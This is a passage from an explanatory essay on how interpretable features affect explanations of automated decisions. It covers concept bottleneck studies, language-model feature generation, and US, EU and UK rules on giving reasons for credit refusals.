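They did find a problem that could affect both kinds of method, which is that concepts are often harder for a network to recognise than the things they explain. They measured this with average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is, where 100% is perfect. For a well-known dataset of 200 bird species, the median was 65.9% for the species and only 2.3% for the concepts. If a network recognises a species far more easily than its markings, it probably isn't relying on the markings. (The test used a simple model on top of an older image network, so current networks would probably do better at both.)

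People have limits too. In an experiment with 125 people, participants marked which concepts they could see in a photo and then guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted:

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
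| Example photos, no concepts | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took longer with explanations that used more concepts, and the extra concepts didn't help them predict the model's output. Even with eight concepts, their predictions were barely better than with example photos. Existing methods used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32, mainly because of people's preferences. When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Since people missed more than a quarter of the concepts when there were eight, a sensible limit for a patient or loan applicant may be much lower.

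Training data still limits the explanations people can get from concept bottleneck models, because someone has to choose the concepts and label the photos before training. Creating this data is expensive, since a dataset of 10,000 photos with 112 concepts needs more than a million labels.

#### Letting language models create the features

For text, language models can now do much of that work, both proposing features that people would understand and filling in the values. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) tried this on data from Kickstarter, Amazon and the programming forum Stack Overflow. On all three, the feature that most influenced the predictions was one that a language model had created. In one case, it was a rating of the spelling and capitalisation in a title, which had a SHAP importance of 1.10, compared with 0.67 for the most influential original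 feature. Adding ten such features also made the predictions more accurate.

A readable feature can still be a poor explanation. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024), a language model created features from reports about food hazards. The most important one was "hazard_type_biological", the language model's prediction of the answer. An explanation that a hazard is biological because another model classified it as biological has the same fault as LendingClub's grades. Developers can avoid this by rejecting any feature that restates the outcome.

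These features exist before the final model is trained, so this is another form of data creation, not a repair. But it weakens Chander and Srinivasan's strong conclusion, because it can make a late correction much easier. If a lender kept the letters and bank statements from old applications, a language model could go through ten years of them and record who had missed a payment and who had recently lost a job, so the lender wouldn't have to wait for new cases.

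The lender would still have to choose the features carefully. An applicant can check "missed two payments in 2024" against their own bank statements. But if the lender asked the language model to rate each letter for "character" from 1 to 5, the ratings would be as obscure as the loan officers' were.

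## What the law requires of the reasons people are given

A lender that refuses someone because of an obscure feature often has a legal duty to explain why. A reason is *accurate* if it names something that really counted in the decision, *specific* if it goes beyond a general verdict, and *understandable* if the recipient can make sense of it. Depending on which of these three possible standards the reasons must meet, the duty may affect only how the lender words its letter, or it may affect which features the lender can sensibly use.

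These are some reasons that the invented lender could give the refused applicant:

| Reason in the letter | Accurate? | Specific? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards" | Yes | No | Yes, but it explains nothing |
| "Low income", as the only reason | No, the external risk estimate counted for more | Yes | Yes |
| "External risk estimate" | Yes | Arguably | No |
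| "Two missed payments last year" | Only if the model used them | Yes | Yes |

The lender can give the last reason truthfully only if it recorded missed payments and trained its model on them. A law that enforced all three standards would therefore limit which features lenders could choose.

### Principal reasons in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. Since 1976, it has also entitled people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. Under Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, a lender has to give its principal reasons. It can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score on its scoring system.

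CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these rules, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the agency thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary requires much less when it comes to helping applicants understand the reasons. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess which way length of residence counts, but they would probably misread "external risk estimate" and think theirs was too high when it was too low.

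Lenders must disclose the real reason even when applicants can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which is understandable, since people know how old their car is, but not necessarily meaningful. The agency evidently expected lenders to use such features, and chose to require their disclosure instead of banning them.

When a lender uses a credit score from another company, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them). If the external risk estimate legally counts as a credit score, the applicant might learn that late payments had lowered it. But the lender must still give the reasons for the refusal itself, as ECOA requires.

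It isn't clear from the commentary whether "external risk estimate" would be specific enough on its own. The lender could argue that its model actually scored this factor. The applicant could reply that this reason is hardly more informative than being told they failed the lender's own scoring system, which Regulation B doesn't accept as a reason.

### Choosing the principal reasons

Lenders have some freedom in how they identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average. The first uses the average for all applicants, and the second uses the average for applicants who only just passed. For the invented lender, the first method gives the same numbers as the SHAP attribution. The commentary also allows other methods that give similar results.

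Suppose the applicants who only just pass have an average income of $50,000, a debt share of 30% and an external risk estimate of 60. These values give a score of exactly 0, the minimum for approval. The refused applicant's shortfalls are then:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Debt share | −0.2 | −0.2 |
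| External risk estimate | −0.6 | −0.1 |

For the same model and applicant, the estimate is the main reason under one method and the least important under the other. This lender could list all three features, but a lender with 23, as in HELOC, would have to leave most of them out. An obscure feature might then appear in the letter under one method but not the other.

Under the rules, the reasons given can also leave out the effect of a blank answer. A lender that has enough information to decide without the answer can't give "incomplete application" as its reason. But if its software replaces the blank with the average, the missing feature won't appear among the reasons either. Suppose the refused applicant had a debt share of 20% but left the question blank. They would score −0.3 and be refused. Answering would have raised their score to 0.1 and got them the loan, but the letter would list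 only income and the external risk estimate.

### Sample forms and the two circulars

Regulation B includes sample forms on which a lender can tick its reasons. According to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials*, the form lists 23 reasons and leaves room for one more. If the real factor isn't on the form, the regulation requires the lender to add it rather than tick the nearest match.

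The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that ECOA doesn't permit lenders to use models so complex that they can't tell why they refused someone, and that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own method. A footnote warns that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The circular limits which models lenders can use, much as Rudin would like, but not which features, so it would allow a one-line formula that used "character".

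CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the sample forms and models that use unexpected data, such as data from consumer surveillance. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) quotes the circular's example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of their profession. In that case, a lender that gave "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even though profession and income are related.

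A duty to give accurate reasons can indirectly affect which features are used. A lender that would have to write "we refused you because you are a hairdresser" might prefer not to use profession at all. American courts have seen deterring discrimination as one purpose of ECOA's notices, since lenders know they must explain their decisions. But the pressure is strongest for features that people understand well enough to object to. Few applicants would complain about an external risk estimate, so the rule could make obscure features more attractive to lenders.

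Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency's own list, shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025, and it doesn't seem to have reissued either since. They were among 67 documents that it withdrew while reviewing its guidance, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". (The status is easy to get wrong. The agency's web page for the 2023 circular now reads only "Content has been archived", but its page for the 2022 circular has kept the full text without any notice of withdrawal.)

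The withdrawal of the circulars did not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, which the circulars interpreted. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns the reasons lenders give. But one removes Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking feature that disadvantaged a protected group much more than others. Lenders therefore have one fewer reason to avoid features such as postcodes.

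Colorado's amended AI law will require more. From 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). An applicant could use this right to correct a wrong income, but would struggle to spot a wrong external risk estimate.

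### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law comes closer to requiring reasons that people can understand. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the organisation must provide it in an intelligible form and in plain language. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on what this means in practice.

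In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That may have been accurate, but Dun & Bradstreet didn't explain how those data had led to the score. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing to it, yet the city council responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

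CK challenged the council's decision, and a court in Vienna asked an expert what a proper explanation would include. The expert's list was:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the information.

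This would make the score simulatable, since anyone with the list could redo the sum. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the Court of Justice instead emphasised that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

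The ruling doesn't require companies to use particular features. But a company that can't explain a feature in terms the customer understands will find it hard to comply, and publishing its formula won't solve the problem. European companies therefore have a stronger legal reason than American ones to think about explanations when they choose features, although this is an inference from the ruling.

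Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, the 2023 SCHUFA case, in which the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The company that calculated the score may then have to explain it, which makes sense because the lender may have bought only the final number. If the invented lender were European, the applicant might be able to ask the company behind the external risk estimate for an explanation, though that company could argue that the lender does not draw strongly on the estimate because the lender's model also uses income and debt share.

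The right covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, which leaves a large gap. A European agency might not owe a family this kind of explanation if its social workers read a risk score and then decided for themselves, as the screeners in Colorado did.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. It treats credit scoring as high-risk and distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Three of its articles matter here:

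| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Provider | Manage the data properly, including their origin, preparation and any assumptions about what they measure | 2 December 2027 |
| 13, transparency | Provider | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| 86, right to an explanation | Deployer | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

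An amendment called the Digital Omnibus recently postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 13, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 wasn't postponed, so it seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those were postponed, so it may have little effect until December 2027.

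Article 10 is the only one of the three that deals directly with the data. It requires providers to consider what their data are supposed to measure and to make the data as free of errors as possible, which should prevent mistakes like the wrong codes in German Credit. The article doesn't require that applicants understand the columns, and a provider could comply with a thorough data dictionary that no applicant ever sees.

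Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret the system, but the deployer is the bank, not its customer. Article 86 covers the customer, even when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. Like the GDPR, it regulates the explanation but lets developers choose the features.

A transitional rule might also discourage improvements. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing obscure features with clearer ones might count as a significant change, and the provider would then have to meet all the requirements at once.

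### Guidance that starts with the data

British guidance goes further than any of these laws in telling organisations what to do about features. It comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. ICO's *Task 2* tells organisations to collect and pre-process their data "in an explanation-aware manner". According to the guidance, decisions are much easier to understand when people can already interpret the features, such as age or location, so organisations should limit feature engineering that turns such data into abstract features.

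This is close to Chander and Srinivasan's argument for starting at data creation, and the guidance adds some practical steps:

- *Record the reasons for labels.* People who label data should note why they chose each label. For example, they should write "this x-ray contains a tumour because…" and not just that it contains one.
- *Say why each kind of data is there.* Organisations should record what the data are, where they came from and why they included them.
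- *Justify complicated data.* An organisation that needs data with countless interacting variables should document the reason and consider the effect on explanations.
- *Track where data came from.* A standard format called PROV can link records across organisations, though it can't explain the model itself.

The advice on labels would help with "character". If loan officers had written a sentence to justify each rating, the lender could tell an applicant why they got a 2. PROV could help with external scores if the outside company agreed to share its records.

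The guidance gives location as an example of an interpretable feature, but it also names postcode as a possible proxy for race that organisations may need to exclude.

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, isn't a statutory code, so an organisation doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. The guidance may also change, since its main page says it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

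*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a voluntary German catalogue for developers and assessors of AI systems, puts similar ideas in a form that an auditor can check. It separates transparency for users and affected persons from transparency for experts, and for both it covers measures on the data as well as on the model. An assessor using it therefore has to consider whether the data make sense to users, and can't rely only on a data scientist's judgment.

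### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Companies often have reasons to keep features obscure, and courts have dealt most directly with trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A judge could therefore understand a score that remains unclear to the person it describes. American lenders face less of a conflict because they have to name the feature but can keep the formula secret.

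Privacy is a more serious problem for anyone who wants clearer features. A lender that replaced an external score with missed payments, job losses and savings would have to hold more details about every applicant, but the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. A single score keeps those details from the lender. Explanations can also reveal information about other people. The list of scores that the expert wanted for CK might have done this, as might an explanation that describes a similar past applicant.

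Lenders may also fear that applicants who understand the features will game them. Whether this is a problem depends on the feature. Someone who pays off a debt to lower their debt share has probably become a safer borrower, but someone who borrows from a relative for a week to inflate their savings has not. Regulation B makes no exception for features that are easy to game, so American lenders have to disclose them if they were principal reasons. That gives lenders an incentive to use features that applicants can't manipulate, and one way to do so is to use features they can't understand. But some features that applicants can understand would also be hard to fake, such as a record of payments over several years.
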